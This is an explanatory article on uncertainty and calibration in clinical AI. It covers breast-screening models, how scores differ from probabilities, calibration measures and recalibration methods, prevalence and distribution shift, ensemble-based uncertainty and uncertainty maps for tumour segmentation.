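# Calibrated uncertainty in clinical AI and the division of work between algorithms and clinicians

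## Diagnostic models, confidence and the roles of doctor and algorithm

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how likely a heart attack is. Developers train the underlying model by running thousands of past cases through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the known diagnoses. Some models take images, some take laboratory values, and language models take text. De Vries, Lip and colleagues note in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) that clinics in the United States and Hungary already use such tools, as does the breast screening programme of the Danish capital region.

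A model returns its answer in the same form whether its training data held thousands of similar cases or none, so clinicians often cannot tell from the answer when to doubt it. Researchers therefore try to attach a measure of uncertainty to each output, and hospitals have to decide who handles the uncertain cases.

### From mammogram to recall

Breast screening is a good example because the task is narrow and ends in a yes or a no. A standard screening examination consists of four mammograms (breast X-rays), two views of each breast. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination independently. If the readers suspect cancer, the service recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

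In Aberdeen's screening service, de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial model named Mia alongside the human readers. About one in ten examinations (1,260) fell outside the model's intended use and were excluded at the start. For the rest, a neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic, with weights set by training) turns the images into a single value between 0 and 1. If the value is above a threshold, the software recommends recall and outlines up to three suspicious regions on each view. If it is below the threshold, the output is "no recall".

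Engineers call the chosen threshold the operating point, and Mia's vendor supplies six. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for tests, so the choice depends partly on how many tests a clinic can afford. At the fairly sensitive setting used live in Aberdeen, the model recommended recall for 14.6% of examinations, while the human readers recalled 4.5%.

Products calculate the score differently. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* describes the method used by Transpara, another commercial model. One set of classifiers and networks finds suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium) and soft-tissue masses, a second set of networks rates each one, and the software combines the ratings into one score for the examination. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish evaluation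 of the model Lunit INSIGHT, each woman's score was the highest score given to any single lesion, so one spot in one view could determine it.

The threshold also discards information. The algorithm recommends "recall" both for an examination that scores just above the threshold and for one that scores close to 1, so the radiologist cannot distinguish the two from the recommendation alone.

### Why a score is not automatically a probability

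A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of cancer. The last step of a typical network converts the output of the earlier layers to a number between 0 and 1, but this conversion does not tie the number to how often cancer occurs. The scores also depend on the mix of training cases. The developers of one Transpara version trained and validated it on about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms, so nearly 5% were abnormal, whereas fewer than 1% of women at a typical screening round have cancer. Scores that fitted the development data would overstate the risk for women at screening.

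Transpara's published score, a whole number from 1 to 10, is explicitly a ranking. According to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, the vendor sets the scale so that about a tenth of normal examinations receive each score. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran the model on 122,969 past examinations from Norway. Roughly 12,400 of them (10.1%) scored 10, and these included 653 of the 752 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. That is a very good ranking, but only about 5% of the women who scored 10 had a cancer that screening detected. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, report a similar result for two other models, with slightly under 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of scores showing no cancer.

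Discrimination is how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly picked diseased case scores higher than a randomly picked healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the cases scored 80% have the disease. Dividing every score by ten would turn a patient's 80% into 8% without changing the ranking or the AUC, so good discrimination is not evidence of good calibration. A clinician weighing a biopsy against its risks needs both.

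### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Once a threshold has turned scores into decisions, one can count how many decisions are right and how many are wrong. The Norwegian figures for ordinary double reading, without AI, are an example. An interval cancer is a cancer that the last screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses between screening rounds.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
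|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 752 | 3,144 | 3,896 |
| Not recalled | 205 | 118,868 | 119,073 |
| Total | 957 | 122,012 | 122,969 |

(The table simplifies slightly: the Norwegian definition also counts as interval cancers some that followed a recall with a negative result.)

Prevalence is the share of the people examined who have the disease, here 957 of 122,969, or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom a test flags: 752 of 957, or 78.6%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears: 118,868 of 122,012, or about 97.4%. Both sound high, but of the 3,896 women recalled only 752, or 19%, had cancer. The reason is prevalence. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the chance that a flagged person is ill is

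(Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

With p at 0.8%, this gives the 19%. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a clinic where 10% of patients had cancer, it would give 77%. The probability of cancer after a "recall" output therefore depends on how common cancer is among the clinic's patients, even if the software is identical.

Sensitivity also depends on which cancers one counts, so a sensitivity figure means little without the follow-up period. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on 115,973 British examinations. The model's sensitivity was 91% when only cancers found by screening were counted, but 54% when the women were followed for 39 months and the count included interval cancers and those found at the next round.

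### When the patients or the machines change

All these numbers depend on the population they were measured in. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or equipment a model was developed with and those it is now used with. Kelly and colleagues encountered it in late 2023, when they connected the Google model to two London screening services without letting it influence care. They had chosen its thresholds using data from around 2016. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so the model still ranked cases as well as before. But at the old thresholds it would have recalled too many women, 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New X-ray machines and changes in the mix of cases were likely causes. After about two weeks the team moved the thresholds, and the model's recall rates fell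 to 6.7% and 10%.

The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites larger jumps in a British programme, where the vendor's preset threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the rate. In both London and this programme, no single output showed any sign of a problem, and people noticed it by watching the totals.

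### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Doubt about a single case has two sources, which call for different remedies. Data uncertainty, which statisticians also call aleatoric, comes from an ambiguous or poor input, and more training would not remove it. One example is a tumour that leaves no trace on the image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers and found no sign of the tumour in 19 of them. Two of the 46 cancers were invisible on mammography even at diagnosis. Software may pick up some traces that people miss, so 19 is an upper estimate of how many of these tumours were undetectable on the screening images. A truly invisible tumour can be found only with another kind of test, such as ultrasound.

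Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. Angiosarcoma, for example, is a rare cancer that grows from the lining of blood vessels, and a training set with several thousand abnormal mammograms may include only a handful of cases or none. A specialist who has treated a few might recognise a clearly visible tumour, but the model's score depends on the tumour's resemblance to quite different cancers. More examples would reduce this uncertainty. Until someone collects them, it is sensible to pass the image to a clinician.

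A single probability doesn't show how much the estimate would change if the model were fitted to slightly different data. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) drew 1,000 random resamples from one set of patient records, fitted a simple model of heart disease risk to each, and compared the models' estimates for two patients. The estimated risks were 55% and 65%, close enough that a doctor might treat both patients alike. But the standard deviation across models (the typical distance from the average) was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. A slightly different set of records could easily have produced a very different estimate for the second patient, so Kompa, Snoek and Beam would collect more information before acting on it.

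### The demand for models that can say "I don't know"

Kompa and colleagues used that example to argue more broadly that medical software needs an equivalent of the doctor's habit of asking a colleague about a puzzling case. They pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for withholding an answer. They compared such models to a hurricane forecast that gives one point of landfall and omits the cone of other likely paths, which leaves officials unable to plan an evacuation.

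Kompa and colleagues' remedy was abstention, in which a model withholds an answer when it is too uncertain. The screen could still display the estimate, but with an alert that a human should look. Abstention leads naturally to deferral, in which the model passes all or part of a case to a clinician. They also expected high uncertainty to signal distribution shift, since a patient unlike any in the training data should produce an uncertain prediction. This is the weakest part of their case, because it holds only if the uncertainty estimate stays reliable under the shift, and they acknowledge that some popular methods had done poorly when tested for this.

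The argument returned in 2025 and 2026 under the name of "humble" AI. The website of the *BODHI Framework*, a design scheme for medical AI, lists 2025 pieces in *The Lancet* and *Nature Medicine* (*Teaching Machines to Doubt*). In 2026 Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour published *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) open *Beyond overconfidence* with an imaginary X-ray system that gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, adds a margin of error, and discloses that its training patients were mostly younger than the 78-year-old being examined. They concede that such a system is still largely fictional.

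Newer proposals would have AI do more than give a number. In MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, the physician Leo Anthony Celi contrasts today's use of AI as an "oracle" with its possible use as a "coach" or "co-pilot", which would request a missing test or recommend a specialist. The patient groups quoted in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* generally wanted to be told about the uncertainty in their own prediction. Neither the 2021 paper nor *Beyond overconfidence* measures whether stating uncertainty improves diagnosis.

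### What the model does and what it leaves to the clinician

How much this matters depends on how the model is used. It can serve as a second opinion, with the clinician seeing its marks or advice while examining the case. The clinician still makes the whole decision, including when to ignore the advice.

When the model acts as an independent reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists in double reading. The other radiologist still reads every examination in full and works with colleagues to resolve disagreements between the two readings.

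An algorithm used for triage determines which cases are read first or how many people read each one. In one arrangement that Larsen and colleagues simulated, no radiologist would read examinations with scores of 1 to 5, and two would read each of the rest. Clinicians see only the cases the algorithm passes on, so they have no chance to correct errors in the others.

The model can also decide on its own which women to recall. Humans then carry out the follow-up tests and supervise the whole system.

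The same software can fill several of these roles, and De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 arrangements for a single program, Mia. But the threshold has to change with the role. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes that a sorting tool needs near-perfect sensitivity but can have low specificity, while a model that replaces a second reader should roughly match a human reader on both.

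Clinicians who work with AI can fail too, through automation bias or deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who would have recalled a woman sees "no recall" on the screen and does not recall her. This bias affects decisions made with the advice in view, and it can occur on the first day with a new tool. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after a period of working with AI. It takes time to develop and shows when the tool is switched off, or when it abstains and leaves a hard case to a clinician who now has less practice with such cases.

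## Measuring and correcting a model's calibration

Whatever role a model has, somebody sets a threshold on its scores, and if the scores run too high, too many patients cross it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million British patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

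### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows cases grouped into bins by score. Each bin is plotted as a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that had the disease on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin overstate the risk.

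Suppose a model scores 1,000 lesions for cancer, and biopsies then settle the diagnoses.

| Lesions | Mean score | Cancers | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | 21 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The sum of the last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

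ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |o_g − s_g|,

where n_g is the number of cases in group g, o_g the observed share with the disease and s_g the mean score. Here it is 0.054. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the same formula for networks that choose among many classes. They compare the network's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is right.

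The model is off by 20 percentage points for the 100 lesions with the highest scores, where a surgeon decides whether to operate. Its ECE is only 0.054, or about five percentage points, because the 700 easy lesions dominate the average. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, so it would be 0.20 here and reflect the error in the high-scoring lesions. However, the largest gap often comes from a group with few cases, where chance alone can produce a large gap.

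The ECE also does not show whether scores are too high or too low. It depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, because overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel out. Scores may be too high for one diagnosis and too low for another, which can make abstention harmful. The ECE does not measure discrimination either. A model that gave every lesion a score of 0.171, the overall share of cancers, would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish cancers from other lesions.

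The integrated calibration index avoids grouping cases by fitting a smooth curve through the outcomes and averaging its distance from the scores, but the result depends on the smoothing method. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool. However, the plot does not show how many cases each point represents unless the analyst adds a histogram.

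### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the score of case i, and y_i is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower is better. Its great merit is that a model cannot improve its expected Brier score by reporting anything other than the true probability.

If every lesion in the example has its group's mean score, the Brier score is 0.096. This is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the Brier score depends on prevalence. A model that always predicts the prevalence p scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% but 0.09 at 10%. For the 1,000 lesions, this baseline is 0.142. The scaled Brier score is 1 − 0.096/0.142, so the model's error is about a third lower than the baseline's.

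The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, and discrimination usually has the larger effect. Replacing the three scores in the example with the true shares (0.03, 0.40 and 0.70) would lower the Brier score only from 0.096 to 0.089, so a 20-point error in the group that matters most barely changes it.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Statisticians who build clinical risk models usually report two other numbers. Both use the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0, 0.90 has 2.2 and 0.05 has −2.9. One then fits a line to the outcomes:

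logit(probability of disease) = a + b × logit(score).

The slope b measures the spread of the scores and should be 1. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model has learned random noise in its training data. If b is above 1, the scores are too close to the average.

The calibration intercept is the fitted value of a when b is held at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) gives much the same information and is easier to read. In the example, the scores add up to 225 expected cancers and there were 171, so O:E is 0.76. The intercept is −0.63 and the slope is 0.87.

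Van Calster, Collins and colleagues use the ADNEX model, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. In a later validation, 434 of 894 women had malignant tumours. The model ranked the women well (AUC 0.91) and spread its estimates about right (slope 0.93), but the estimates were too low overall (O:E ratio 1.23, intercept 0.81).

The calibration intercept and slope describe only a straight line on the logit scale, so they can equal 0 and 1 even when the calibration curve bends away from the diagonal. The slope alone shows even less, because it can be exactly 1 when every estimate is far too high. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

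These measures correspond to levels of strictness. Mean calibration requires only that the average score match the prevalence, and weak calibration also requires the right spread of scores. Moderate calibration requires the observed share to match the score at every level of risk. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which no real model achieves. None of these levels has an agreed cut-off, but *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) gives one example. In its simulation, a model counted as mean-calibrated if its average was within one percentage point of the truth, and as weakly calibrated if the intercept and slope were also within 0.1 of their ideal values. The model in the example misses the first threshold by more than four points.

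### Temperature scaling and logistic recalibration

Engineers can often correct a model's scores without retraining it. One method, temperature scaling, adjusts the logits, which are the numbers a network converts to probabilities. Engineers run the network on cases that it did not train on and whose diagnoses are known. They then find the single number T, the temperature, that makes the known diagnoses most probable when every logit is divided by T. The software divides each new patient's logits by this T before converting them to probabilities.

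A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Guo and colleagues found the method very effective on ordinary photographs. For one 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of parameters instead raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it overfitted the small calibration set.

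Logistic recalibration, nearly the same as what engineers call Platt scaling, corrects scores using the line from the previous section. It fits a and b together on local cases with known outcomes. For each new patient, the software takes the logit of the score, multiplies it by b, adds a, and converts the result back to a probability. For the 1,000 lesions, a = −0.68 and b = 0.87, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.77, 0.50 becomes 0.34, and 0.05 becomes 0.04. The ECE falls from 0.054 to 0.026, and the gap in the top group narrows from 20 points to 7.

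Temperature scaling would do almost nothing for these lesions. It divides each score's logit by a temperature T, so a score of 0.50, which has a logit of 0, does not change. The method corrects a model whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low, but this model's scores are too high in both the top and bottom groups. Lowering the top group's scores requires a higher temperature, while lowering the bottom group's requires a lower one. The best compromise is T = 1.01.

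Neither method changes the ranking of cases when the question is disease or no disease. Dividing two lesions' logits by the same positive T, or multiplying them by the same positive b and adding the same a, leaves the higher logit higher. The AUC and the list of patients in the top 5% therefore stay the same, so recalibration cannot correct poor ranking. With several possible diagnoses, temperature scaling preserves the order of the diagnoses within each patient.

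Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative that replaces the line with a step function that never decreases. It can follow bends but needs more data. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports a case with too little data. A model built on patients from 2004–2005 had a slope of 2.06 when applied to patients from 2010–2021, which means its predictions were not nearly extreme enough. Isotonic recalibration on 205 cases overcorrected this, lowering the slope to 0.14 and making the predictions far too extreme.

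The same corrections work for language models if there is a probability to correct. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complex method on models answering medical examination questions and reduced the ECE by 0.23 to 0.33, but reports that temperature scaling calibrated the models equally well with fewer resources. The right probability is often hard to obtain. When a model writes out a diagnosis, it calculates the probability of each next piece of text, which is not the probability that the diagnosis is correct. The confidence it states in words is different from both.

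In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) had a medical imaging model score a fixed list of possible answers instead of writing text. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of a text-writing version built on the same base model, and its accuracy was similar on most tasks. The scoring version also received more training signal per image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

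Guo and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the source changes, the earlier fit may no longer hold. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

### What prevalence does to a score

The simplest shift is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose developers calibrated a model on cases half of which were cancer, and the model gives a new patient a score of 0.80. The odds of cancer are then 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. At 50% prevalence, the odds before the image were 1, so the image multiplied them by 4. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often such a score occurs in people with the disease as in people without it.

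Now take the model to a screening programme where 0.6% of people have cancer. The starting odds are 0.006 / 0.994, or about 0.0060. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.024, which is a probability of 2.4%. The same "0.80" that meant four chances in five now means about one in 42. In general, with old prevalence p₁ and new prevalence p₂,

new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)].

On the logit scale, this adds the same constant to every score, here −5.1. Temperature scaling only divides the scores by a number, so it cannot make this shift. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical imaging tasks, found that temperature scaling could not correct for a changed prevalence, but a method with an added constant could if the calibration cases were reweighted to the new mix. A hospital may not know its prevalence until it has followed up its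 patients. The successor paper, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that software can reliably estimate prevalence from the new images without further labelling by doctors.

The prevalence adjustment assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both settings, which requires diseased patients to look the same in both, and healthy patients too. Often they differ. Tumours in a symptom clinic tend to be larger than those in screening, and patients there without cancer may have cysts or other lumps that resemble it. If a score of 0.80 were only twice as common in screening patients with cancer as in those without, the probability of cancer would be 1.2%, not 2.4%. New scanners can also change the ratio. The formula also fails if the model already includes the reason prevalence differs. If a clinic has more disease because its patients are older,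 and the model uses age, adjusting for prevalence counts age twice.

The formula can be badly wrong, as it would have been for a model of coronary artery disease that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe. In the development data 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% at the Innsbruck hospital that later tested the model, so the formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 1.75. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck (intercept −1.04, slope 0.63), which could be detected only from local patients' outcomes, and the adjustment would have made the overestimation worse.

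### Calibration across hospitals and patient groups

Most of the recent studies find that a model's ranking of patients holds up better in new settings than its calibration does. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* concerns patients who have had an aortic repair. At the original hospital, the calibration intercept was 0.005 and the slope 1.007, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. At a second hospital, the slope was 0.859, but the intercept was 1.633. If the slope were 1, that intercept would mean that patients given a 20% risk of a long stay actually had a 56% risk. Patients at the second hospital generally stayed longer, possibly because of different discharge policies, which scans do not show.

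A model's calibration can also worsen over time. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), models developed on heart transplants from 2000–2016 predicted one-year deaths for 2020–2022. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios ranged from 0.642 to 0.917, meaning that fewer patients died than the models predicted, probably because care had improved.

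In these two cases, changing the intercept would correct much of the miscalibration. The intensive-care model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day* is harder to correct. Its developers fitted one temperature and applied it unchanged to held-out patients from the same database and to three outside cohorts. In all four groups the largest error was among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk of death, but the model underestimated their risk in two groups and overestimated it in the other two, so no single correction would suit all four.

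In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration was worse the more the patients and outcomes at a new site differed from those in the development data. Good calibration at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that its patients and outcomes resembled those in the development data.

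Some studies report more encouraging results, but these need careful reading. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested a model that looks for weak pumping of the heart on chest scans. Its Brier score at a second institution was 0.117, and the study describes calibration as stable. About 17% of the cases there were abnormal, so always predicting 17% would have scored 0.144. The Brier score changes little with miscalibration, so a stable value is weak evidence of stable calibration. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* reports Brier scores of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.52 for three surgical outcomes in 174 outside patients and interprets them as supporting clinical use, with recalibration. If the study used the usual formula, predicting 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25, which is as good as or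 better than the model's score on all three outcomes.

Recalibration cannot fix a model that is poor at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes what happened when researchers moved kidney disease models to a hospital database that lacked seven of the inputs and filled these in with estimates. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

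A model can be well calibrated across a hospital but wrong for particular patients. If it overstates risk by ten percentage points for half the patients and understates it by ten for the other half, its average prediction is still right. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* examined Pacmed Critical, a program for intensive-care units, and found that models from single hospitals performed comparably at other hospitals but risked poor calibration for subgroups of patients.

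The remedy is to draw the plot and calculate the intercept and slope for each group separately. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* did so for a model already in use, by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. (Readers comparing such studies should check the sign of the intercept, because this one describes a positive value as overestimation, the reverse of the usual reading.)

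### How often studies report calibration, and how many cases a check needs

Many studies never assess calibration. The systematic reviews that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite found that researchers assess it far less often than discrimination. The 2023 study of prevalence shifts found that only one of the 53 papers it checked mentioned recalibration. Researchers who do assess calibration may only inspect a plot by eye, which was typical of the eight kidney disease models that the 2026 kidney study discusses.

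Calibration curves are also unreliable in small samples. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, in which the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Yet among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. A hospital with one such sample could easily recalibrate a model that needed no correction.

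Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model from the expected prevalence, the spread of the scores and the desired precision. For the covid-19 model, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives 1,056 patients by Riley's method and 1,181 by a Bayesian one. The calibration slope determined both numbers, with a target confidence interval 0.30 wide, or roughly 0.85 to 1.15.

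About 43% of those covid-19 patients deteriorated, so there were plenty of outcomes. In breast screening, where prevalence is 0.8%, it takes about 25,000 women to collect 200 cancers, and the interval cancers among them are found only later. The group near the treatment threshold also needs enough cases of its own. In the example, 70 of the 100 highest-scoring lesions were cancers, which puts the true share between about 60% and 79% and rules out the stated 90%. With seven cancers among ten lesions, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

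A hospital with few cases can still compare the number of cancers it found with the number the model predicted. If the two numbers clearly differ, it can adjust the intercept alone, which requires estimating only one number, and leave the slope unchanged until it has more patients.

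## Expressing uncertainty in tumour detection

Even a well-calibrated score of 0.50 does not show whether the image is ambiguous (data uncertainty) or the model has learned from too few similar cases (model uncertainty). To tell the two apart, engineers compare the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. Conformal prediction instead replaces the score with a list of diagnoses that remain possible.

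### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, trained separately for the same task. Each network starts from different random weights, and some teams also train each one on a different resample of the patients. The ensemble's answer for a new image is the average of the networks' probabilities, and the spread of those probabilities measures disagreement. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on images like those in the training set. On an unfamiliar image, their answers depend more on their starting weights, so they tend to vary more. Kompa and colleagues' 1,000 models of heart disease risk, each fitted to a different resample, used the same principle.

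The drawback is that storage, memory and the computation needed for training and running all grow roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times. Each run uses a different random selection of units and so behaves like a slightly different network. The software then averages the probabilities from these runs and measures their spread.

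Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one network, although the running time grows with the number of runs. Because the runs share most of their weights, they often make the same mistakes, and their predictions vary too little. Hossain and colleagues, who use dropout in their own method for medical examination questions, found that deep ensembles were better at ranking answers by their risk of being wrong.

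Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement under either method. If the training set contained no angiosarcomas, all five networks might assign one a high probability of being a harmless growth, because they learned from the same images and labels.

### Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty

Engineers often measure doubt by entropy. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a probability p is

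H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.29 when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and is 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1.

An ensemble allows two calculations with this formula. The entropy of the mean probability gives the total uncertainty. The mean of the networks' separate entropies gives the data uncertainty, because it measures how undecided a typical network is about the image. The difference between them is the model uncertainty, which statisticians call mutual information:

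model uncertainty = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p).

Suppose five networks score two lesions for cancer.

| | Outputs of the five networks | Mean | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lesion B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A screen that showed only the mean would display 0.50 for both lesions. The image of lesion A is ambiguous to every network, and further training on similar images would probably not help. For lesion B, four of the five networks give probabilities near 0 or 1 but disagree with each other, so the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

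The calculation assumes that each network's probabilities are accurate. If all five networks are overconfident, their separate entropies are too low, and the data uncertainty looks smaller than it is. The model uncertainty depends on how different the networks are. Even so, the two quantities behaved differently in tests of *DUET-Net*, a model that classifies brain tumours on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Model uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while data uncertainty overlapped between the two groups. This overlap is plausible because an ambiguous image can still lead to a correct guess.

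### Uncertainty maps over a tumour outline

Some models outline a tumour instead of naming it, a task called segmentation. The model gives every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of being tumour, and the outline encloses the voxels above 0.5. The software can therefore calculate the uncertainty for each voxel and display it as a coloured map over the scan.

*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) quantifies uncertainty in outlining meningiomas, the most common tumours that originate in the brain and its coverings. Doctors often watch a meningioma for years and need to know whether a larger measurement reflects growth or measurement error. The team trained its networks on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients and tested them on 68 scans in which neuroradiologists had outlined the tumours by hand.

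Each network produced two amounts of evidence for every voxel, e₁ for tumour and e₀ for healthy tissue, and the software turned them into a range of plausible probabilities (a beta distribution) with the mean

(e₁ + 1) / (e₀ + e₁ + 2).

In evidential deep learning, a network estimates the evidence for and against a tumour, and this evidence determines a distribution over the probability that a tumour is present. With no evidence, the mean is 0.5 and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With 99 units of evidence on each side, the mean is still 0.5, but nearly all of the distribution lies between 0.43 and 0.57. Each network needs to run only once, but a single network can give unreliable estimates, so Guennoun and colleagues combined five.

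Guennoun and colleagues split the variance of the probabilities, whereas the previous example split entropy. They used the average variance within each network's distribution as "aleatoric-like" uncertainty and the variance between the networks' means as "epistemic-like" uncertainty. The first is an imperfect measure of data uncertainty, because it is close to zero for a voxel with plenty of evenly balanced evidence, even though such a voxel is as ambiguous as possible. Guennoun and colleagues treat the split as mainly illustrative and expect a single interval to be more practical in clinics.

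The maps were nonetheless plausible. Data uncertainty was high along tumour borders, where one voxel can contain both tumour and healthy tissue. Model uncertainty clustered around changes left by surgery and where the tumour touched large veins, which also look bright on scans after contrast agent is given. When the team blurred the scans, the maps of a tumour with sharp borders hardly changed. For a tumour in the cavernous sinus, a cramped space behind the eye, uncertainty rose and the outline became less accurate. In two other patients, uncertainty rose although the outline remained about as accurate, so a coloured area does not always mark an error.

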